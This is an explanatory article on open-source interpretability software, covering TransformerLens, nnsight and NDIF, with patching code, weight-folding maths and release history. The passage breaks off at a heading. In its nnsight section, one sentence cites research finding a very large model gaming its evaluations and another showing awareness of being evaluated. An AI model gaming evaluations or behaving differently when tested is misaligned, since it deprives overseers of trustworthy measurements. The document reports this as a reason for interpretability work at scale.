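# Open-source interpretability libraries: TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia and related tools

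## What interpretability researchers need from software

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program to recover something like its source code. Most of the work now concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well, but doesn't explain how those numbers produce the behaviour. To find out why a model gave one answer rather than another, a researcher has to record values in the middle of the computation, change some of them, and see what happens to the output.

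Interpretability research takes special software, and since 2022 much of it has come from independent researchers and small nonprofits. Five of the best-known tools are TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer. TransformerLens and nnsight are Python libraries for reading and changing a model's internal values. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite those values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, ideally with one direction per recognisable concept. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing and trying out such directions, and circuit-tracer draws diagrams showing which directions contributed to a particular output. These tools work mainly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters outsiders can download.

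### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split varies from model to model. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information only from earlier token positions to later ones. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

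Researchers mostly describe this computation in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A layer adds its output to the vector it received and leaves the rest of that vector in place. So each token position has a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer contributes. After layer $k$ it is

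$$x_k = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_k$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_i$ is what layer $i$ added at that position. In a small model the vector has hundreds of entries, in a large one tens of thousands. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position in the input. To write a longer text, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

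An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. Examples are the residual stream after layer 10 at the word "Tower" and the output that a single MLP adds there. (People also use the word for a single neuron's value or for the grid of attention weights in a layer.) Parameters stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for every text, so researchers study activations to find out what the model did with a particular sentence. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can remove or replace a single layer's contribution and still have a vector that the later layers can process.

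### Why ordinary frameworks get in the way

Most open models are implemented in PyTorch, the standard framework for building neural networks. Engineers designed PyTorch and the software around it to train models or answer users' requests efficiently, and both are more efficient when the software discards intermediate values as soon as possible. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) likewise observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that the usual infrastructure suits training, while reverse engineering needs something else.

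PyTorch offers one way to access a model's internals, the hook, which is a function attached to a point in the model that can read or change the activation passing through it. For example, *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) uses a hook of about six lines on an MLP in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B to set three neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt "The truth is the". The model's completion flips in meaning, to something like "lie".

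PyTorch's hooks can't easily reach some of the values researchers need. PyTorch organises a model as nested modules, and Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that its hooks generally expose only what enters or leaves a module. They therefore miss a value that is computed and used entirely inside an attention module. The library from Hugging Face, the site where most people get open models, can return some internal values on request, but only after the run has finished, when it is too late to change them. Hooks also stay attached until someone removes them, so an experiment that crashes halfway can leave its edit in the model and distort the next experiment without warning.

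Optimizing code for speed can hide the values researchers want to study. Elhage and colleagues warned that the most readable form of a computation is probably not the fastest. For example, an attention layer's output can be written as a sum with one term per head. Efficient code instead stacks the heads' results and multiplies them all by one large matrix, so it never stores the separate terms that someone studying a single head wants.

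Some serving engines, the programs that run models for many users at once, fuse the whole attention calculation into a single operation on the graphics processor (GPU) that never writes out the attention weights. Yu and colleagues built a tool to copy activations out of such engines. It slowed batch jobs by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent, but it could not reach the attention weights of a small Qwen model on vLLM, a popular open-source engine. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), vLLM on its own limits what users can do with a model's internal states and rules out most methods that change those states to adjust the model's behaviour. Ko, Fang and colleagues wrote a plug-in at IBM to fill the gap. To save memory, training code often discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass, so a naive hook fires twice and counts everything double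 (*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, 2026).

These remedies for serving engines date from 2026. Before that, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, researchers tended to write new hook code for each experiment or build their own version of the model with built-in access points.

### Caching and activation patching

One of two operations researchers constantly need is caching, which means running the model on a text and storing its activations for later use. Storing every activation is convenient for small models and short texts but quickly becomes impractical for larger models or longer texts. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, so a 33-token sentence produces 12 × 33 × 33, or about 13,000, attention weights in each layer, and that number grows with the square of the text's length. Software therefore has to let researchers choose which activations to store.

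The other is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to measure how much it affects the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and cache its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
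3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one chosen activation with its cached value from the clean run.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the activation carried something that matters to the answer. To put a number on this, researchers usually take the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and rescale it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

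In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, so the model favours Paris, and −1.0 in the corrupted run, so it favours Rome. With the patch, it is 2.0. The score is (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

Patching this one activation recovered three quarters of the gap between the two prompts, but the layer it came from does not necessarily do three quarters of the computation. Scores for different activations need not add up to 1, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier layers. For example, patching the residual stream at the last position after the last layer gives a score of exactly 1, regardless of how the model computed it.

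A high activation patching score does not show that the model depends on the patched activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. If the model answers "Paris" only when two components both carry the right signal, restoring either one alone scores 0, although corrupting either one ruins the answer. If one of the two is enough, restoring either scores 1 and corrupting either does nothing. Some real models have something like this second arrangement, with backup heads that take over part of the job when a researcher disables the main head. The paper cites a measurement in which the backup made up for about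 70 per cent of the loss, so the main head looked less than a third as important as it was.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes only the landmark, so a component that establishes that the answer should be a city scores about 0 however important it is. The method of corrupting the prompt can matter as well. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing the subject with a similar one, as above, with adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which nearly disappeared with replacement. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times higher, though replacement gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks. They prefer replacement because noise can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces.

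Finally, the score depends on which quantity goes into the formula. If Paris and Rome were the only possible continuations in the invented example, the probability of Paris would be about 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.88 in the patched run. The formula would then give a score of roughly 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they advise checking the two logits separately because a patch that merely damages the model can raise the score by lowering the logit of "Rome".

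A single patch reveals little, so in practice researchers sweep over many locations. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* gives a small example. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and Mary then hands over some milk; the sentence stops just before the recipient, who should be "John". The corrupted prompt makes John the giver. GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 4.276 on the first and −2.738 on the second. The code then patches the residual stream at every layer and position, one run each, or about two hundred runs for one sentence in a twelve-layer model. In the resulting grid, the relevant information stays at the giver's name, the only token that differs between the prompts, until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token. The same sweep is possible with bare PyTorch hooks, but it is tedious, and a mismanaged hook could ruin any of the runs.

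### Garcon, and the people without it

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Anthropic built for internal use because notebooks with PyTorch hooks stopped working once a model was too big for one machine. A researcher started a Garcon server by specifying a name and the location of a stored model, then connected to it from a notebook. The server provided a list of named probe points, such as the output of the MLP neurons in layer 4. The researcher could attach a function to any of them to save the activation or replace it for the rest of the run. A few lines of code could switch off a single neuron, and the same code worked when different layers of the model ran on different machines.

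The attached functions ran on the server with the model, which mattered for large jobs. To find the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, a researcher may want to run millions of examples. A Garcon probe could keep a running top ten at each layer and discard the rest. Sending every activation back to the notebook would have been orders of magnitude slower. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing distributed systems. The company's interpretability team came to use it for "essentially all" of its work, including work on small models, partly because the server already had the model in memory, which shortened the wait for the first plot.

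Outsiders could read about this but not use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's model code and infrastructure, and they offered to talk to people at other laboratories who wanted to build something similar. That was not much help to students working with GPT-2 on a laptop.

Neel Nanda, who helped write Garcon, left Anthropic and tried to do research on his own. In the note that accompanies TransformerLens, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good software for using and training models, but very little for looking inside them. He wrote TransformerLens as a public successor to Garcon and modelled its main features on Garcon's interface.

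His career also shows how loose the term "independent" is. It refers to people who work outside AI laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train their own leading models, but these people may still have ties to the laboratories. When Nanda gave an interview to the podcast AXRP in early 2023, he was an independent researcher who had worked at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind.

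Two of the five tools have other origins. A university group wrote nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and most of his colleagues, including David Bau, were at Northeastern University in Boston. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the work on circuit-tracer, which implements a method that the company developed. But both tools are best understood alongside the community's own. nnsight meets the same need as TransformerLens in a different way, and researchers choose between them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, as a collaborator on circuit-tracer, and the diagrams that the tool produces appear on Neuronpedia's website.

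## TransformerLens: reading and editing a model's activations

Nanda published the library in 2022, first under the name EasyTransformer. On an early front page for the library, *Transformer Lens*, he complained that computer programs could speak English at roughly a human level while nobody knew how they worked. "This offends me greatly," he wrote. He wanted people outside the AI companies to be able to start research with a small model in Colab, Google's browser notebook. In his note on TransformerLens, he argued that many of the field's open problems need neither a large model nor much computing power.

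Garcon attached its probes to Anthropic's own model code. Researchers outside Anthropic had to work with open models, which differed in their implementations, the names of their parts and the arrangement of their weight matrices. Nanda therefore wrote a single transformer implementation and loaded the weights of other people's models into it.

### One transformer for every model

TransformerLens was originally built around `HookedTransformer`, a class that implements a complete transformer for people who want to study it. The call `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")` fetches the trained weights from Hugging Face, renames and reshapes them to fit the library's layout, and loads them into Nanda's implementation. Hugging Face's version of the model is not used after that. The layout is the same for every model, so an attention layer's matrices always have one slice per head, and the matrix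 that feeds an MLP's neurons is always named `W_in`. Code written for GPT-2 could therefore run on any other supported model after changing the model name in the first line. The reference page for the class, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, puts the number of supported models at more than 50, all of them GPT-style. BERT and T5, older models with a different overall structure, needed their own classes.

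PyTorch's hooks reach only a module's inputs and outputs, so Nanda added a module called a `HookPoint` at every point of interest. It returns its input unchanged and exists only to give hooks something to attach to. Each `HookPoint` has a predictable name. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters layer 5 (counting from 0), and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` is that layer's grid of attention weights. The library can also calculate each head's separate contribution, which efficient code never stores, but users have to switch this on because it uses a lot of GPU memory.

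Two calls do most of the work. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits together with the activations, which the user looks up by name. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the user's own functions attached at chosen hook points and detaches them at the end. Each function receives the activation and can return a replacement, and the model carries on with whatever comes back. The following code patches one activation in GPT-2 small, using a sentence like the one about John, Mary and the milk:

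```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

clean = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave the milk to")
corrupted = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the milk to")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]).item()

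clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10, :] = cache[hook.name][:, 10, :]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_pre", patch)]
)

score = (logit_diff(patched_logits) - logit_diff(corrupted_logits)) / (
    logit_diff(clean_logits) - logit_diff(corrupted_logits)
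)
```

The three dimensions of `activation` index the text in the batch, the token position and the vector entry. The function `patch` overwrites the vector at position 10, the giver's name, with the vector the model computed there for the clean sentence. At layer 5 the information about the giver is still at that position, so the score should be close to 1. With `blocks.10` in place of `blocks.5` it should be close to 0, because the corrupted information has already moved elsewhere. A full sweep runs the same code inside two loops, one over layers and one over positions. Later versions need even less code. The notes for release 1.1.0, preserved on the security company Safety's page *Transformer-lens*, list ready-made patching functions and an option to stop the run at an early layer.

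The giver's name is at position 10, counting from 0, because `to_tokens` adds a special beginning-of-sequence token to the front of every text. Without that token, the name would be at position 9, since the comma is also a token. Attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and so lose information about whatever token is there. The library adds the extra token even for models trained without one, such as GPT-2, because this seems to give better results. The extra token often causes off-by-one errors, and it can make the same sentence produce different logits in TransformerLens and in Hugging Face's code even though the model is the same.

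### Three changes to the weights

By default, `from_pretrained` also rewrites the weights it loads, in ways that should make them easier to interpret without changing the model's predictions.

The first change concerns normalisation. Every attention layer, every MLP and the final unembedding read the residual stream through a step that rescales it, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. GPT-2 uses a version called LayerNorm. For a residual vector $r$ it computes

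$$c = r - \text{mean}(r), \qquad v = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(c^2)}}, \qquad \text{output} = v \odot w + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The component that reads the output then multiplies it by its own matrix $W$ and adds its own bias $B$. Multiplying by $w$ and then by $W$ is the same as multiplying once by a combined matrix, so the library stores the combination and drops $w$ and $b$:

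$$W_{\text{new}} = \text{diag}(w)\,W, \qquad B_{\text{new}} = B + bW$$

In TransformerLens, this is called folding. In an invented example with two entries, $v$ is (1, −1), $w$ is (2, 3), $b$ is (0.5, 0), and a neuron has input weights (4, 1) and no bias. LayerNorm's output is (2.5, −3), and the neuron computes 4 × 2.5 − 3 = 7. After folding, the neuron's weights are (8, 3) and its bias is 2, so it computes 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. The original weights make the first entry look four times as important as the second, but the ratio that applies to the normalised vector is 8 to 3. Since $v$ always sums to zero, the library can also subtract the average of the two weights from each, which gives weights of (2.5, −2.5) and the same output of 7.

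Folding leaves the division in place. No fixed matrix can reproduce it, because it depends on the text and doubling $r$ leaves $v$ unchanged. The library's mathematical note, *further comments*, recommends treating the divisor as a constant for each token in most analyses, and considering it more carefully when the component under study makes up a large part of the residual stream.

The second change follows from the first step of LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's average from each entry. Suppose an MLP adds (5, 1, 0) to the residual stream. The average of those entries is 2, and every later component first subtracts the average of the whole vector, so adding (3, −1, −2) would have the same effect. The library therefore centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream, subtracting the average in advance. The benefit is doubtful, and the note's only comment on why removing this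 direction is helpful is "I have no idea! I'm not convinced it is".

The third change applies to the unembedding matrix. The formula that converts logits $z$ into probabilities is the softmax, and it ignores any constant $k$ that is added to all of them:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + k}} = \frac{e^k e^{z_i}}{e^k \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −2) both give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The second set is the first minus its average. TransformerLens builds this subtraction into the unembedding matrix, so the logits at each position average zero across the vocabulary. Otherwise, a head that raised every logit by 2 would seem to favour the right answer, although it had no effect on the prediction.

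A fourth, smaller change moves a constant term from the individual heads to the attention layer as a whole. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the term contributes the same amount whatever the head attends to and doesn't need to be assigned to a particular head.

### Where the changes fail

Each argument depends on the model's architecture, and many newer models differ from GPT-2. Llama and most models since use RMSNorm, which divides by the size of the vector without first subtracting the average. Folding still works, but centring the writing matrices would change the predictions. The 2.x code, reproduced line by line in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, skips centring with a warning. It does the same for some of Nanda's own small models, which have RMSNorm before the unembedding because of a "dumb bug" in his old training script, according to a comment in the code.

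Some models squash their final logits so that they cannot exceed a limit, and this breaks the softmax argument. With a limit of 5 and the usual formula, $5 \tanh(z/5)$, logits of (4, 2, 0) become about (3.32, 1.90, 0), and the top token gets a probability of 0.78. Logits of (2, 0, −2) become (1.90, 0, −1.90), and the top token gets 0.85. The newer source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), turns centring off for such models, and it also has an exception for OLMo 2, which normalises after each layer instead of before it. `HookedTransformer` ends up with a different set of changes for each family:

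| Type of model | Fold normalisation | Centre writing matrices | Centre output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (GPT-2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RMSNorm (Llama) | Yes | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm, several alternative MLPs per layer (Mixtral) | No | No | Yes |
| Normalisation after each layer (OLMo 2) | No | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm, limited logits (Gemma 2) | Yes | No | No |

The weight changes can also introduce rounding errors. They are exact in algebra, but folding multiplies weights stored with limited precision, and the results have to be rounded again. Mixtral is especially sensitive because each of its layers has several MLPs, known as experts, and sends a token through only the few that score highest, so a tiny error can send the token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests at half precision, the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of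 about 0.002. It recommends skipping the weight changes or using higher precision.

Even when the probabilities match exactly, the activations do not. Centring the writing matrices alters the residual stream, so its norm at a given layer differs between `HookedTransformer` and Hugging Face's version of the same model. Individual logits differ too, although the difference between two logits is the same in both versions. Tools designed for the original model can therefore give wrong results. For example, Tuned Lens, a package that estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, applies the final normalisation itself. Its documentation includes an instruction to load GPT-2 with folding switched off, because the learned part of the normalisation would otherwise be applied twice. A researcher who compares results from two papers needs to know which version of the activations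 each used.

### The price of reimplementation

A single implementation made analysis code portable across models, but someone had to extend it whenever a lab released a model with a new feature. By 2026 the class had separate branches for four ways of encoding token position. A small mistake in one of these branches would rarely produce an error message. The model would still write fluent text, slightly different from the original's, so a researcher could study it without realizing that it didn't match the released model.

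Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over the library in 2024 and spent part of the first month asking users what was wrong with it. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that users commonly did not know how to add a model and found it hard to make sure that the library's logits matched Hugging Face's. Meyer wanted every contributor to submit a table comparing the two sets of logits, and planned a tool to produce it. Automatic tests covered the smallest model in each family, but the smallest Llama had 7 billion parameters, too many to load for every test. One proposal was to test an untrained miniature with the same structure, which would catch a missing step but could show little about the accuracy of the real model.

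Release notes from the following months record errors of the kind that worried Meyer. Version 2.2.0 dates to 8 July 2024, according to the package index piwheels. Safety's copy of its notes lists an improvement in accuracy "across the board" and includes a strong recommendation that everyone update. Three days later, version 2.2.1 corrected the calculation of the separate results of attention heads. Version 2.9.0, from November 2024, fixed a problem with Bloom, a family of multilingual models. According to Safety, these models had produced "weird outputs" whenever the library reused stored results from earlier tokens to speed up text generation. The release also stopped adding the beginning-of-sequence token to Bloom's inputs, and according to the notes, a number of models now behaved more like the Hugging Face versions.

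Fixes like these improve the library but also cast doubt on some earlier results. The amount of doubt depends on the experiment. An error that shifts every logit by a few thousandths is unlikely to change which head a patching sweep picks out, but a mistake in the per-head results could greatly affect the findings of a paper about heads.

Version 2.0, from the first half of 2024, changed little in how the library worked. Its main purpose was to promise that, from then on, only a new major version could remove anything. During the 1.x releases, developers had renamed parts of the library without warning, so a project written for version 1.0 might fail on 1.17. Meyer also removed a recent addition for attaching sparse autoencoders to a model and sent its users to SAELens. The announcement suggested three longer-term ways to support more models: a general wrapper around Hugging Face's code,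 plug-ins that people could publish themselves, and a tidier configuration system. Meyer thought it "very likely" that none of them would be the answer.

### Version 3.0: wrapping the original model

Jonah Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, released version 3.0 on 17 April. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called adding new models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models piled up. Version 3.0 addresses this with a new class, `TransformerBridge`, which keeps Hugging Face's implementation and wraps it in TransformerLens' interface, an approach nnsight had used from the start.

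TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes how the bridge loads a model. The bridge first loads the model, its settings and its tokeniser from Hugging Face. It then selects an architecture adapter, a file that maps each standard component to its location in that model's code. For Hugging Face's GPT-2, for example, the adapter links the embedding `transformer.wte`, the stack of layers `transformer.h` and the unembedding `lm_head` to the names `embed`, `blocks` and `unembed`. Finally, the bridge places hook points on all the components it has found.

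Some adapters have to do more than translate names. An attention head uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. GPT-2 calculates all three with one large matrix, so the bridge has to split the result before a researcher can edit the queries alone. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by a constant, and the adapter has to account for this before changing any weights. The bridge also uses PyTorch's plain attention code, which is slower than the fused version but returns the attention weights.

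One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, including fine-tuned variants, so 48 adapters could cover about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families. The 9,000 models should load, but the developers have not tested them all. They are still working through the bridge's model list, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, which gives a status and a verification date for each entry. They check the quality of generated text only in English.

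For existing users, most of the change is in how they load the model. In the patching experiment above, the first two statements become:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

`to_tokens`, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. Hook points have more regular names, such as `blocks.5.hook_in` instead of `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre`, but the old names still work.

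The bridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them by default. The last line of the new code calls `enable_compatibility_mode` to apply the three changes. TransformerLens' migration guide calls the new default the biggest change in behaviour. The patching score is the same with or without the line, apart from rounding, because it uses only the difference between two logits. The line does affect plots of the residual stream's length and analyses that multiply a component's output directly by the unembedding matrix. Anyone reproducing such a result from an older paper will get different numbers, with no error message, if they forget the line.

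Version 3.0 also removed two small features that Meyer had marked for removal in 2.0. The bridge lacked several options for loading models, including splitting a model across GPUs and loading only its first few layers. The lack of multi-GPU loading limited anyone who wanted to use the new range of larger models.

The bridge can't start a run from a middle layer because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers, and this limitation looks permanent. With `HookedTransformer`, a researcher could save the residual stream at layer 20 and start the next run from there, without repeating the first twenty layers. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* rules out the two possible workarounds, one because it would break whenever Hugging Face changed its code and the other because it would corrupt the model's state. The bridge can still stop a run early.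 The interface isn't completely uniform either, because some DeepSeek models have an attention design that offers no separate hook points for the inputs to queries, keys and values.

Wrapping the original model makes it much less likely that the library's outputs will differ from the model's, but a wrong adapter can still cause a mismatch. Version 3.0 therefore came with tests that compare each adapter's output with Hugging Face's, and contributors of new adapters have to run them. Larson also plans a better tool for finding out why a newly added model's outputs don't match.

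`HookedTransformer` still works, but the developers have deprecated it, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. Larson's announcement described the removal as intended but not yet official. Version 4.0 may also drop the old hook names. The migration guide sets no earlier deadline for people whose code runs and who don't need newer models. Many tutorials and published experiments use the old class, so if it is removed, researchers would have to convert that code or install an old version of the library.

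### After 3.0

Later 3.x releases restored some of the missing features. By June 2026 the bridge could again split a model across several GPUs and set the maximum length of the input. It could also load intermediate versions of a model saved during training, which researchers use to study when a behaviour first appears. The releases also added a way to get the activations for a whole generated answer along with the text, although it requires an extra run of the model.

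The adapters now also cover models that Nanda didn't have in mind. TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The main verification suite is designed for transformers, so the developers check Mamba with 81 separate tests. A copy of the repository on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, shows work on image and audio models and an adapter for 154 translation models from the University of Helsinki. The person who wrote that adapter started from the existing one for BART, a related model, and listed the differences, such as how positions are encoded and an extra bias added to the logits.

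The title of that change includes the words "Fable Sweep", which suggests that Anthropic's Claude Fable model helped write it. Larson had announced in April that a Claude-based tool would draft adapters from a model's Hugging Face listing, and hoped to eventually automate the work entirely. Using a language model for this is fairly safe because an adapter that connects the wrong parts will usually fail the comparison with Hugging Face's outputs. The comparison is a weaker test of hook points, because a hook in the wrong place doesn't change the output unless someone uses it.

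## nnsight and NDIF: working on the original model, locally or remotely

nnsight, a library from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, has always wrapped the original model, leaving its code and weights unchanged. It gives researchers access to the values that pass between the model's parts. The group also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF runs nnsight experiments on models too large for most researchers' own machines.

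According to its front page, NDIF's *nnsight* package works with any PyTorch network, not only transformers. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, includes wrappers for image generators, Hugging Face language models and the serving engine vLLM.

### An experiment inside a tracing context

In nnsight, the John and Mary patching experiment looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

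model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

clean = "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave the milk to"
corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the milk to"

with model.trace(clean):
    giver = model.transformer.h[4].output[:, 9].save()

with model.trace(corrupted):
    model.transformer.h[4].output[:, 9] = giver
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
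```

In Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, `transformer.h` is the stack of layers. The output of layer 4 is the residual stream as it enters layer 5, so this is the same patch as before. The giver's name is at position 9 here because nnsight doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token to GPT-2's input.

Each `with` line opens what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a tracing context. The indented lines look like ordinary PyTorch, but they don't take effect immediately, because the model hasn't run yet and there are no activations to read. nnsight collects the instructions until the block ends, then runs the model and carries out each one at the point where it applies. Only values marked with `.save()` are kept after the run, so a researcher who needs one vector doesn't fill the GPU's memory with thousands of others. The edit also ends with the run, so there is no hook to forget to remove.

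In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nnsight translates the block into an intervention graph. They treat the model as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ is the set of values, $A$ the set of operations (in practice, PyTorch modules) and $E$ the arrows between them. The experiment is a small graph of the same kind, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Getters are arrows that carry a value from the model into the experiment, and setters are arrows that carry a result back:

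$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

For example, an edit that doubles the output of layer 5 uses a getter to read that output, multiplies it by 2, and uses a setter to pass the product to layer 6. The combined graph must not contain a loop. An edit can use the output of layer 5 to change layer 20, but it can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5's.

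The graph describes the experiment and is separate from any running model. nnsight can save it as a JSON file, which a researcher can archive or send to another machine. It can also check the shapes of all the tensors before running anything. The disadvantage is that Python doesn't behave normally inside the block. A line such as `x + 1` adds an entry to the graph instead of producing a number, and the developers had to provide a replacement that does this for each of PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations.

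According to the NNsight developers' guide, recent versions of the library instead extract the code from the block and run it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code asks for the output of layer 6, the thread waits until a PyTorch hook at layer 6 delivers it. The code therefore handles real tensors. However, researchers have to write their instructions in the order in which the model reaches the layers, because they can't change layer 0 after layer 6 has run.

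### Sending the experiment to the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted experiments to be portable because they thought interpretability had fallen behind the models it was supposed to explain. For each of 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the field, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used only models that scored below 40 per cent. Much better open models were available by then, the best of them Llama 3.1 405B.

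They attribute part of the gap to engineering. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers have to spread it over several machines before an experiment can start. That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't distinguish researchers who were held back by engineering from those who chose smaller models. Nanda had argued that many open problems need only a small model, and a researcher who agreed would be counted in the same 60.6 per cent.

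There is some evidence that model size matters for safety research in particular. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which introduces a tool hosted on the UK government's GitHub account, cites work that found a model with about 750 billion parameters gaming its evaluations and one with a trillion showing awareness that it was being evaluated, but found neither behaviour in smaller models.

With nnsight, a researcher who has an NDIF key can move an experiment to a large model by adding `remote=True`:

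```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B")

with model.trace(clean, remote=True):
    giver = model.model.layers[4].output[:, 10].save()
```

The researcher's computer downloads only the model's structure, not its weights. The download goes through Hugging Face, so people without Meta's authorisation to use Llama can't use it through NDIF either. NDIF keeps the full model in memory, split across GPUs if necessary. Each group of GPUs receives the whole experiment and applies it to its own slice of the weights, and the server sends back the values the experiment saved.

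Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model avoids transferring a lot of data. In Llama 3.1 70B, a residual stream vector has 8,192 entries, or about 16 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. Saving it after all 80 layers for a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 1.3 gigabytes, which would take over 20 seconds to transfer at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of the group's tests. If the server calculates a logit difference and returns only that, it sends a few bytes.

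Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, also ran researchers' code alongside the model. Because it accepted arbitrary code, users could not safely share a model, and each researcher had to start a separate instance. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that NDIF can let many users share one instance because an intervention graph adds to a run without altering the model, and because users access only a copy of the parameters. This argument applies to intervention graphs; a server that runs researchers' own Python needs additional safeguards.

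### What NDIF hosts

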